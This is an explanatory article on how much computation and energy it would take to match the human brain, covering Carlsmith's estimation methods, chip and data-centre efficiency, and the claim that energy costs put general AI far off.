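# The Computing and Energy Cost of Matching the Human Brain, and What It Implies for When General AI Arrives

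## The comparison between brains and computers, and the argument built on it

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly as much as a dim light bulb. The data centres that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems draw up to hundreds of millions of watts. Some scientists conclude from this contrast that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a long way off. AGI here means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Critics answer that the argument compares the wrong quantities, or that an AI's electricity bill matters little compared with the cost of human labour.

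The computing hardware at the largest AI data center, the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Colossus 2 followed at about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

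New Carlisle's power capacity equals the power use of about 52 million brains at 20 watts each. That ratio doesn't mean much by itself. The site need not use its full capacity, and Epoch AI expects about one in five of its estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. A data centre can also run many jobs at once for different users, rather than working as a single mind. A useful comparison has to specify what work each side is doing, and for how long.

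### The brain in numbers

Brains compute with neurons, cells that send each other brief electrical impulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, the connection between two neurons, it can release chemicals that change how likely the second neuron is to fire. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, uses figures of 86 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, or about 1,200 to 12,000 synapses per neuron.

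Most of these cells are quiet most of the time. Olin-Ammentorp uses an average of 0.7 spikes per second per neuron. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, considered 0.1 to 1 most plausible, which is lower than many earlier estimates assumed. The brain's energy supply also limits the rate. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, notes that an average above 3.1 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

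Multiplying Olin-Ammentorp's synapse counts by the firing rate gives roughly 70 to 700 trillion synaptic operations per second. A synaptic operation is one signal passing through one connection. Writers often equate it with one multiplication in an artificial neural network, as Olin-Ammentorp does while conceding that this is reductive. Estimates of the brain's total computation differ by many factors of ten, largely because authors disagree about how much cellular detail a computer has to reproduce.

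The 20-watt figure comes from the brain's share of the body's energy use. A human body uses about 100 watts, and the brain, at about 2% of body weight, takes about 20% of that power, according to *The restless brain*, a paper on the brain's spontaneous activity. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) uses a lower figure of 12 watts. The difference hardly matters when the computer in the comparison uses millions of watts.

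More importantly, the brain's power use is steady. Changes in what the brain is doing often add less than 5% to its baseline consumption, so a person doing algebra uses barely more energy than a person daydreaming. The energy used for arithmetic or speech isn't measured separately, so any figure for the energy of one mental task depends on how much of the 20 watts we decide to attribute to it.

### Chips, training and inference

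AI researchers commonly measure a computer's work in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs each second. AI developers get most of their FLOP from accelerators, which are chips for AI arithmetic. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia invented for rendering images. A GPU does many calculations at once, whereas a conventional processor works through data in sequence. The V100, a GPU that cost about $10,000 when Carlsmith wrote, performs up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A single H100, a newer GPU, draws hundreds of watts.

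These chips run an artificial neural network, which is a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are the model's parameters, which correspond loosely to synapses. Training is the one-off process that sets the parameters from data. Usually, the network makes a prediction, the software measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over a vast dataset for weeks or months. Training therefore requires running the system many times. Carlsmith's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which trained on about 5 million games.

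Inference is running the finished model to produce output. For a language model, that means reading and writing tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A developer pays for training once but pays for inference with every request. Brains don't separate training from inference. As Olin-Ammentorp points out, a person can take in new information and apply it immediately.

### Power, energy and a mismatch of units

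A watt is a rate of energy use, one joule per second, while a watt-hour is an amount of energy, 3,600 joules. Electricity bills charge for the amount used. A 2,000-watt kettle that boils in three minutes uses 100 watt-hours, as does a 10-watt LED bulb left on for ten hours. The kettle has 200 times the bulb's power, but the two cost the same to run for those periods. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* estimates that a typical question to the chatbot, with the older GPT-4o model, takes roughly 0.3 watt-hours, which the bulb would use in under two minutes.

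FLOP/s is a rate of computation and FLOP is an amount, just as watts are a rate of energy use and joules are an amount. Dividing a chip's operations per second by its watts gives operations per joule, the usual measure of energy efficiency in hardware.

A common error in informal debate is to compare the energy used in a training run with the power of a waking brain. Energy is a total and power is a rate, so this is like comparing a distance with a speed. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, could lead readers into this error because it gives almost 1,300 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and a few paragraphs later gives 20 watts for the brain. The article itself compares the 20 watts with the power of a supercomputer, which is at least the same kind of quantity.

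Converting the brain's power into energy requires choosing a length of time. At 20 watts, a brain would take about 7,400 years to use 1,300 megawatt-hours. People disagree about whether the fair period is an afternoon's work, a childhood or the evolution of the species, and the choice changes the answer by many orders of magnitude.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a complaint of this kind at a summit in India in February 2026. As quoted in TweakTown's *OpenAI boss says AI is energy efficient*, Altman called it unfair to compare the energy used to train a model with the energy it takes "one human to do an inference query". Altman said that training a human also takes a lot of energy, because it takes 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman would rather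 compare the energy a trained model and a person each use to answer a question, and thinks AI has probably caught up by that measure. Altman is not neutral, since he runs a company that sells AI, but he is right to object to comparing training with a single act of thought.

Comparisons of power with power avoid the mismatch, and they have circulated for at least twenty years. Zimmer (2006), in *You're a Dim Bulb*, reported an early version from the Stanford bioengineer Kwabena Boahen. In it, the brain performs 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second on 10 watts, and a computer that matched it would need a gigawatt, a hundred million times more. In a later version from NIST, the US standards institute, the brain performs 10¹⁸ operations per second on 20 watts, and the Frontier supercomputer needs 20 megawatts to match it, a million times more. The ratio is a hundred times smaller in the later version,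 even though the brain's assumed number of operations is a hundred times larger.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a much smaller gap because it compares the brain and AI hardware on the same kind of task. In its comparison, a 20-watt cortex outperforms AI hardware drawing several hundred to several thousand watts at pattern recognition, which puts the factor in the tens or hundreds. These ratios differ partly because chips have improved, and much of the rest of the difference comes from the choice of what to hold equal.

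Physics also limits how little energy computing can use. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. This is called the Landauer limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer, who published it in 1961. At body temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At room temperature (300 kelvin), one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. The limit applies only to operations that destroy information, so a reversible computer could in principle use less energy, although Sandberg notes that correcting its errors would also take energy. A FLOP handles many bits at once, so it isn't equivalent to a single erasure.

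### The argument in four premises

Plenty of people cite the gap without drawing any dates from it. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, use the million-to-one figure to make a case for research into brain-like computing. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, search for design principles in the way brains keep learning over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy. Getting from the gap to a forecast takes further steps. Proponents word them differently, but the argument needs something like this:

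1. Matching human abilities takes about as much computation as the brain performs, including the many processes the brain carries on at once.
2. Computers need far more energy than the brain to do that much computation.
3. Gains in efficiency will not close the gap soon.
4. Extra electricity cannot make up the difference.

Therefore general intelligence in machines is distant.

Premise 1 treats a fact about brains as a requirement for machines. Many versions of the argument leave this premise unstated, but Stiefel and Coggan state it explicitly. They presume that intelligence equal to a human's, however defined, "will not be achieved without equivalent computational complexity". In their view, clever software shortcuts can't substitute for that complexity.

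The premise that the brain runs many processes at once matters to people who doubt that today's AI is representative of what the brain does. While someone holds a conversation, the brain is also handling sight and sound, planning, moving the body and keeping it alive. On this view, a system that only writes text does just part of this work, so its energy use reveals little about how much energy all of it would take. GPUs also run many operations at once, so whether the premise holds depends on which kind of parallel processing its defender means.

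How much computing the brain does depends on what counts as computation. *Natural Intelligence* (2025) uses the broadest measure, the "bio-op", which includes information processing inside cells. By that measure, one person does more processing than all the world's data centres combined, and the paper concludes that it is perhaps too soon to expect AI to match the efficiency and sophistication of natural intelligence.

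The other three premises fit into one line of arithmetic. Let g be the number of times more energy that today's computers need for the brain's computation, and let e be the number of times more efficient computers become by some later date. The power a machine would then need to work at the brain's pace is

P = 20 watts × g / e

Premise 2 makes g large, premise 3 keeps e small, and premise 4 limits P. At today's efficiency, P is 20 megawatts if g is a million and 20 terawatts if g is a trillion. The argument's strength therefore depends mostly on the size of g, which depends on how much computation premise 1 requires.

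The formula describes running a machine. The same four premises can also be used to make a separate argument about training it, with an amount of energy in place of a rate. A reader could accept one argument and reject the other. Carlsmith also distinguishes running a system from training it. He argues that even if a computer had enough FLOP/s to do everything a brain does, that wouldn't mean such AI was coming soon, because creating and training the system is a substantial further challenge.

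Stiefel and Coggan find the energy argument persuasive, as the physicist Lawrence Krauss did in a 2015 version of it. Sandberg, replying to Krauss, rejects it because a machine need not use the same energy as a person for the same cognitive task. Jacob Cannell, in discussion of the online essay *Brain Efficiency*, thinks the obstacle to AGI is a lack of knowledge of how to build it. He also thinks that using a hundred times the brain's power wouldn't matter much, because human workers cost tens of thousands of times more than the energy they run on. The essay still treats brain efficiency as important for AGI forecasts, partly because it bears on how much further hardware could improve once machines match the brain.

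## How much computation the brain performs

The energy argument needs an estimate of how much computing the brain does, and published estimates range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second. Much of that range comes from people estimating different things: the computing needed to simulate the brain's biology, to reproduce the signals neurons send each other, or to do the brain's tasks equally well by any method.

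Simulating the biology takes the most computation, and the amount depends on how much detail the simulation includes. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) reviews estimates that Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in 2008. The lowest is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a coarse model of populations of neurons. A network of individual spiking neurons takes 10¹⁸, a model that includes the cells' metabolism takes 10²⁵, and one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules takes 10⁴³.

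The largest of these figures are a poor guide to how much computation thinking requires, just as the computation needed to simulate every air molecule around a wing doesn't measure how hard it is to fly. Carlsmith instead estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task that a human brain can do, given the right software. One of his examples is reading a paper submitted to the journal Nature and, within a week, writing a review as good as an average reviewer's.

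He compares this to planning a brick bridge with only one existing bridge to study. Counting its bricks shows how many would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Likewise, studying the brain can show that some amount of computation is sufficient, but not that it is necessary.

Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how much computation the brain performs. He puts the most weight on the "mechanistic" method, which adds up the brain's signals. The "functional" method scales up from one region of the brain, the "limit" method uses physics to set a ceiling, and the "communication" method compares how brains and computers move data.

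### Adding up the signals

The mechanistic method starts from the idea that a process inside a cell affects what a person does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. Most of the arithmetic then happens at the synapses:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

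The low estimate assumes 10¹⁴ synapses, 0.1 spikes per second and one FLOP per spike, which gives 10¹³ FLOP/s. The high estimate assumes 10¹⁵ synapses, one spike per second and 100 FLOP per spike, which gives 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

One FLOP might be enough because a spike's main immediate effect is to raise or lower the next neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A computer can do that with a single low-precision addition. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

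The allowance of 100 FLOP covers effects that a single addition misses. For example, a spike's influence on the receiving neuron builds up and fades over several milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgets 40 FLOP for that. The rest is a safety margin.

Older estimates mostly use the same multiplication with different inputs. Bostrom reached about 10¹⁷ operations per second in 1998 by assuming that signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second. A later study of the brain's energy use put the average firing rate in the cortex at 0.16 spikes per second. The assumed firing rate alone can therefore change an estimate by two or three orders of magnitude.

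In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle used energy to estimate how much computation the brain performs. Many axons, the fibres that carry spikes away from a neuron, have insulation with regular gaps, and the signal jumps from gap to gap. Merkle estimated that one jump uses 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so 10 watts would power 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second. According to Sandberg, Merkle assumed that this was about the number of synaptic operations and arrived at a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ per second.

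That range falls inside Carlsmith's, but Merkle probably assumed too much energy. Sandberg also reports that spiking uses only about 13% of the brain's energy, or 2.6 of its 20 watts. Correcting for this lowers Merkle's figure of 2 × 10¹⁵ to about 5 × 10¹⁴.

### How simple a model neuron can be

A model of the brain also has to work out when each neuron fires. Neurons are thousands of times rarer than synapses, so this might seem cheap. But the synapse budget covers only the moments when a spike arrives, about once a second or less, while many simulations update every neuron at least 1,000 times a second. The two differences roughly cancel, and the cost of firing depends on how complicated each model neuron is. These are Carlsmith's figures, rounded:

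| Model of one neuron | FLOP per millisecond | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 0.1 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model | 13 | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 1,200 | 10¹⁷ |
| Seven-layer network fitted to a cortical neuron | 20 million | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Detailed biophysical model of a cortical neuron | 10 billion (very rough) | 10²⁴ |

The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic of neuroscience, uses differential equations to track how easily different ions flow through a neuron's membrane. Simulating each tenth of a millisecond takes 120 FLOP. Eugene Izhikevich's model has only two equations and doesn't represent the ion flows separately, so it needs about 1/90 as much computation. Izhikevich argues that it can still produce the same kinds of firing patterns, such as spiking that slows down under a steady input. Models simpler than his can't do that.

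Sandberg concludes from this comparison that choosing the right abstraction could easily cut the computation needed by a factor of 100. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model has more detail than the brain's tasks require, and he uses it for his high-end estimate.

His evidence is suggestive but not strong. In one review, simplified models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons, a common type in the cortex. However, the experimenters used cells in a dish and injected current directly into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites, the branching fibres that receive most incoming signals.

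### Dendrites

Dendrites can produce their own spikes as well as pass signals along, so a model may need to include them. One set of recordings in living animals found five to ten times as many spikes in the dendrites as in the cell body. Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to model when neurons fire.

Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested to Carlsmith that the branching shape of dendrites limits how much computation they add to a model of a neuron. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP and converting the total into an output takes perhaps 10 more, for 1,010 in all. If ten branches instead each add up 100 inputs and do their own conversion, each branch takes 110 FLOP. Combining the branches and converting the result takes another 20, so the total is 1,120. The neuron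 can do more interesting things, but modeling it takes only 11% more computation. Even with a separate branch for every input, the computation would rise by a factor of about 11 at most.

The weakness of this comparison is that it assumes the computer processes every input at every time step, while Carlsmith's synapse budget counts only the spikes that arrive. If the branches still need updating a thousand times a second, those updates could multiply that budget by 100 or 1,000.

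The best evidence in Carlsmith's report for a high figure comes from a 2020 paper by Beniaguev and colleagues. They trained an artificial neural network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, what a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron would do. The network needed seven layers with 128 channels each to fit the model well. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor, NMDA, a single hidden layer was enough. Running the seven-layer network for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

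The brain's abilities may not depend on all of this computation, for three reasons. Beniaguev and colleagues describe their network as an upper bound, because a smaller one might fit just as well. They also tried to match the voltage and the timing of individual spikes precisely, which the brain's tasks may not require. Finally, something can be hard to predict without being a powerful computer. Forecasters use supercomputers to predict hurricanes, for example, but a hurricane can't be used for the other calculations a supercomputer does.

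Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a real cortical neuron a task that needs a network of that size, such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith says that if neurons could do useful tasks thought to need very large networks, that would be very strong evidence that simple models are inadequate.

Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher, estimated about 10²¹ FLOP/s in a 2015 essay by including possible computations in dendrites and other parts of the neuron. Two other authors also got 10²¹, one by treating proteins as processors and the other by counting the states of microtubules, which are tiny tubes inside cells. These matching figures don't support each other much, because the three authors disagree about which parts of the cell do the computing.

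### Time steps, learning and other cells

Time resolution can affect the estimate as much as dendrites do. A computer that has to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, needs 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds. If the whole brain needed such precision, simulating it would take far more computation, but owls may get it from a specialised circuit or by combining many less precise signals.

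The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. Simple rules, in which a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity on both sides of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the method AI developers commonly use to train neural networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. A more elaborate theory gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, and might multiply the computation by up to 30. All of these estimates fit within the allowance of 100 FLOP per spike.

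Some changes are also slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses form, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. But Carlsmith points out that deciding whether to make a slow change can still require fast calculations. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told him that the brain might also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which greatly outnumber synapses. If so, the budget for learning would be too small.

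Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are unlikely to change the total by much. Besides keeping neurons alive, they can influence behaviour. In zebrafish, glia called astrocytes accumulate evidence that the animal's actions aren't working, then trigger a change in behaviour. But the brain has about as many glia as neurons, so even if each took as much computation to model as a neuron, the total would only double. By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which suggests that it does less signalling.

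The whole method could also overestimate how much computation the brain performs. Carlsmith imagines applying it to the V100, a GPU with about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors that switch up to 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle and get 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

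Counting the computation done by every neuron could similarly overstate how much a computer would need. Neurons are noisy, and the brain seems to use many of them to represent the same thing. One study found that about ten variables could describe the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons. A computer with reliable parts might not need that duplication.

### Scaling up from one part of the brain

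The functional method avoids some of these problems by starting with a computer system that already does the job of one part of the brain. The retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye, is a popular choice because scientists know roughly what it does. It processes the image and sends the result to the brain along about a million fibres.

The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion. At 100 calculations per detection and ten detections per second for each optic nerve fibre, the whole retina performs 10⁹ calculations per second. The rest of the brain is a thousand to a million times larger, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy or synapses, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain.

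Moravec left out some of what the retina does, such as anticipating motion and adjusting to different light levels. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes that the retina sends. Scaled up to a whole retina, these networks would need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which implies 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain.

These estimates for the retina differ by a factor of at least 10,000. This may be partly because Moravec was trying to perform the retina's function, while the later researchers were trying to reproduce its signals. Carlsmith suspects that the later networks are larger than necessary and treats them as only weak evidence for a higher figure.

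Carlsmith also makes an estimate from the visual cortex, which processes what we see. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, takes about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For his middle estimate, Carlsmith multiplies this by 100 because the network falls short of human vision in several ways. He also assumes that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

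Carlsmith calls his inputs to this calculation "very made-up". He notes that the visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, so it is unclear what share of it an image classifier replaces.

In 2019 Eric Drexler, who has written on future technology, made similar comparisons with software that does more recognisably human work. His estimate for the whole brain was 10¹² FLOP/s based on speech recognition and 10¹³ FLOP/s based on Google's translation system. Both estimates depend on guesses about how much of the brain each task uses, but they address how much computation it takes to match the brain at a task more directly than any count of synapses does.

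### What the brain's energy supply allows

The limit method applies the Landauer limit to the brain's power supply. Sandberg divides 20 watts by 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit and gets a ceiling of about 1.6 × 10²² irreversible operations per second. That energy per bit is less than half the standard value at body temperature, which Carlsmith uses to get a ceiling of 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second.

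A FLOP that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, so an ideal computer running on the brain's power could do at most about 10²¹ such operations per second. The multiplication circuits in real digital computers erase many more bits, which lowers the maximum to about 10¹⁹ per second.

None of this strictly limits how much computation it would take to match the brain. The brain doesn't compute in FLOP, and if some of its computing is reversible, imitating the brain might take more than one FLOP for every bit it erases.

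Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely, mainly because the brain's parts use far more energy than the minimum. A typical spike in the cortex uses over ten billion times the energy needed to erase one bit. The brain can use at most about 2 × 10²⁰ molecules of ATP, which supplies cells with energy, per second. The AI researcher Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. If so, the brain does the equivalent of at most about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

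The brain may erase information far more slowly than its energy supply would allow. Sandberg cites work on a simple model of neurons in which each spike loses about one bit of information. At roughly one spike per second per neuron, the whole brain would lose 10¹¹ bits per second, about 11 orders of magnitude below the limit set by its energy supply.

If these limits hold the brain to at most about 10²² irreversible operations per second, the most extreme estimates, 10²⁵ and 10⁴³ FLOP/s, are unlikely to be the amount of useful computing it does. They are probably closer to the amount of computing needed to simulate the brain's chemistry on a digital computer.

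### How much data the brain moves

Computers spend much of their time and energy moving data around, and so does the brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore measures the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS). This unit comes from a test for supercomputers, in which the machine searches a huge random network by following the links, or edges, between its points. In the brain, the neurons are the points and the synapses are the links, so each spike that crosses a synapse counts as one traversed edge:

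1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

The best supercomputer in the 2014 rankings reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, just above the bottom of this range. The comparison is loose because each point in the test network has about 32 links, while a neuron has thousands, and because AI Impacts assumes that following a link does the same work as passing on a spike.

To convert TEPS to FLOP/s, AI Impacts used eight top supercomputers, which performed about 500 to 600 FLOP for every edge they traversed. At the same ratio, the brain would perform 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But the ratio depends on what supercomputer designers chose to build, and there's little reason to expect the brain to share it. The estimate also isn't very independent of the mechanistic method, since both begin by multiplying synapses by firing rates.

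Christiano compared the brain with a single V100 GPU instead. He roughly estimated that the brain moves about 10¹¹ bytes per second between nearby neurons, while the V100 moves about 10¹² bytes per second to and from its memory. If the chip is at least as good as the brain at moving data, it might be at least as good at computing too, which would put the brain at or below the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

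A computer with enough FLOP/s to match the brain could still be short of memory. If each synapse stores about one byte, the brain holds 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bytes, and it would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s to hold as much. Izhikevich ran into this problem when simulating a brain. Storing the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which he didn't have, so the program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step.

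### How likely the different figures are

Carlsmith concludes that a computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could probably match the brain's abilities if it had suitable software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. He finds the arguments for a figure below his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s more convincing than the arguments for a figure above it.

These probabilities are one person's judgement from evidence available in 2020. Carlsmith warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards lower figures. He attributes much of the disagreement to whether people start with a simple model and want a reason to add detail, or start with the full complexity of the cell and want a reason to leave anything out. Several experts admitted that opinions on the subject, sometimes including their own, came partly from gut feeling or from wanting their own research to matter.

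A complete working model of a simple animal would help to settle this, but none existed when Carlsmith wrote. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even so, no one had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers still lacked much of the necessary knowledge about the worm's cells, so a shortage of FLOP/s didn't seem to be the main obstacle.

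Ten V100s could in theory perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷, more than the top of Carlsmith's range. If his range is right, the first premise of the energy argument doesn't by itself imply that general AI is far off, because machines with that much computing power have existed since at least 2020.

The estimate of the brain's computation also makes a large difference to the energy gap. In his 2015 version of the argument, Krauss wrote that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. Sandberg divided that figure by the average energy per operation of computers at the time and got about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second. If 10¹⁵ operations per second is enough, Krauss's estimate of the power needed is about 400,000 times too high.

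## Energy used to do a task: the brain and trained models

Comparing the energy that brains and trained models use requires a unit of work. The main options are an arithmetic operation, a word and a correct answer. Computers usually look worst per operation and much better per finished piece of work.

### Energy per operation

Dividing an estimate of the brain's computation by a chip's operations per joule gives the power a computer would need to match it. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), an H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt on 16-bit numbers. At that efficiency, matching a brain estimated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take about 700 watts, or 36 times the brain's power. Popular comparisons that put the gap at a factor of a million use much higher estimates of the brain's computation.

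Nvidia's Rubin, a newer GPU, is more efficient, especially with shorter numbers. Nvidia lists its speed as 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 17.5 × 10¹⁵ for 8-bit numbers, which Carlsmith guessed would be precise enough to model the brain's signals. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives the chip's power rating as 2,300 watts, up from 1,800. Dividing speed by power for both chips gives these figures:

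| Estimate of the brain's computation | H100, 16-bit | Rubin, 16-bit | Rubin, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 7 W | 6 W | 1.3 W |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 710 W | 580 W | 130 W |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 71 kW | 58 kW | 13 kW |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 710 MW | 580 MW | 130 MW |

The power needed to match the brain depends far more on the estimate of the brain's computation than on the choice of chip. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, the low end of Carlsmith's range, both chips would use less power than a brain. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, the H100s would use about two-thirds of the power capacity of the largest AI data centre.

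Other companies' chips are about as efficient. A table in heise online's *Microsoft Azure* lists Google's TPU v7 at 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and an estimated 1,000 watts, which makes it slightly more efficient than Rubin. Google says its eighth-generation chips deliver twice as much performance per watt as the TPU v7, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*. If that holds for 16-bit arithmetic, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take a little over 200 watts.

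All of these figures leave out the rest of the data centre. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) also counted ordinary processors and memory, idle machines kept ready for surges in demand, cooling and power conversion. The total was about 1.7 times the energy used by the active AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the GPUs' share of power in AI data centres at about 40%, which implies a factor of 2.5. With these overheads, the H100's 700 watts becomes 1,200 to 1,800 watts, as much power as 60 to 90 brains use.

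According to Nvidia's more optimistic specifications, a 100-megawatt site could hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs and perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. That is about 630 watts of total site power per 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, assuming the chips run at peak speed.

Chips rarely reach that speed when they run language models, because they are idle much of the time while the model's parameters load from memory. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy use of a server with two Nvidia GPUs running Qwen3.8-27B, a freely downloadable model with 27 billion parameters. Producing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 54 billion FLOP. When the server handled many requests at once, its GPUs used 0.54 joules per token, or about 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. When it handled one request at a time, they used 17.5 joules per token, or about 3 × 10⁹ FLOP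 per joule.

Even the busy GPUs reached only about a fourteenth of the H100's peak efficiency. At that rate, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take about 10 kilowatts, as much power as 500 brains use. The true shortfall from peak efficiency is smaller, because this calculation leaves out the computation the GPUs did to process users' prompts. Still, an H100 at peak efficiency would use 36 times the brain's power, and in practice the ratio could easily be in the hundreds.

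Shorter numbers also save less in practice than listed speeds suggest. Rubin's listed speed is more than four times higher with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. But Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared 28 pairs of models that differed in this way, and the 8-bit versions used only about a quarter less GPU energy. Both versions had almost the same test scores, which supports the idea that 8 bits are usually enough.

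Olin-Ammentorp divides the brain's synaptic operations per second by its 20 watts and gets 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per second per watt, or roughly 0.03 to 0.3 trillionths of a joule for each signal that crosses a synapse. In a survey of 170 AI accelerators, most fell short of even the lower figure of 3.5 trillion, although some chips that used 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or exceeded it.

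Newer chips are more efficient. Rubin's listed speeds imply about 7.6 trillion operations per second per watt with 8-bit numbers and 15 trillion with 4-bit numbers. Microsoft's *Maia 200* describes a chip that performs over 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second within 750 watts, or more than 13 trillion per watt. Chip makers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, so a fair comparison with synapses requires halving these figures. The halved figures are still within the brain's estimated range, towards the bottom. However, they are based on peak speeds, whereas the brain's figure is an average over its normal activity.

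Brains and models probably need different numbers of operations for the same task, so energy per operation alone is not a good guide to energy per task. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a chatbot's reply takes roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a person who spends a minute on the same reply uses 600 times as much computation. The chatbot could then use up to 600 times as much energy per operation and still use no more energy on the reply. If the brain performs only 10¹³ FLOP/s, the person uses only six times as much computation, but the computer's disadvantage in energy per operation also mostly disappears.

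### Words and chatbot replies

People in conversation speak at about 200 words a minute, or 3.3 words a second. Olin-Ammentorp divides the brain's power by this rate:

20 joules per second ÷ 3.3 words per second = 6 joules per word

Most people speak at 100 to 300 words a minute, which works out to 4 to 12 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp used public measurements of 12 language models running on H100 or newer B200 GPUs and assumed two tokens per word. The models used clearly less energy per word than people did.

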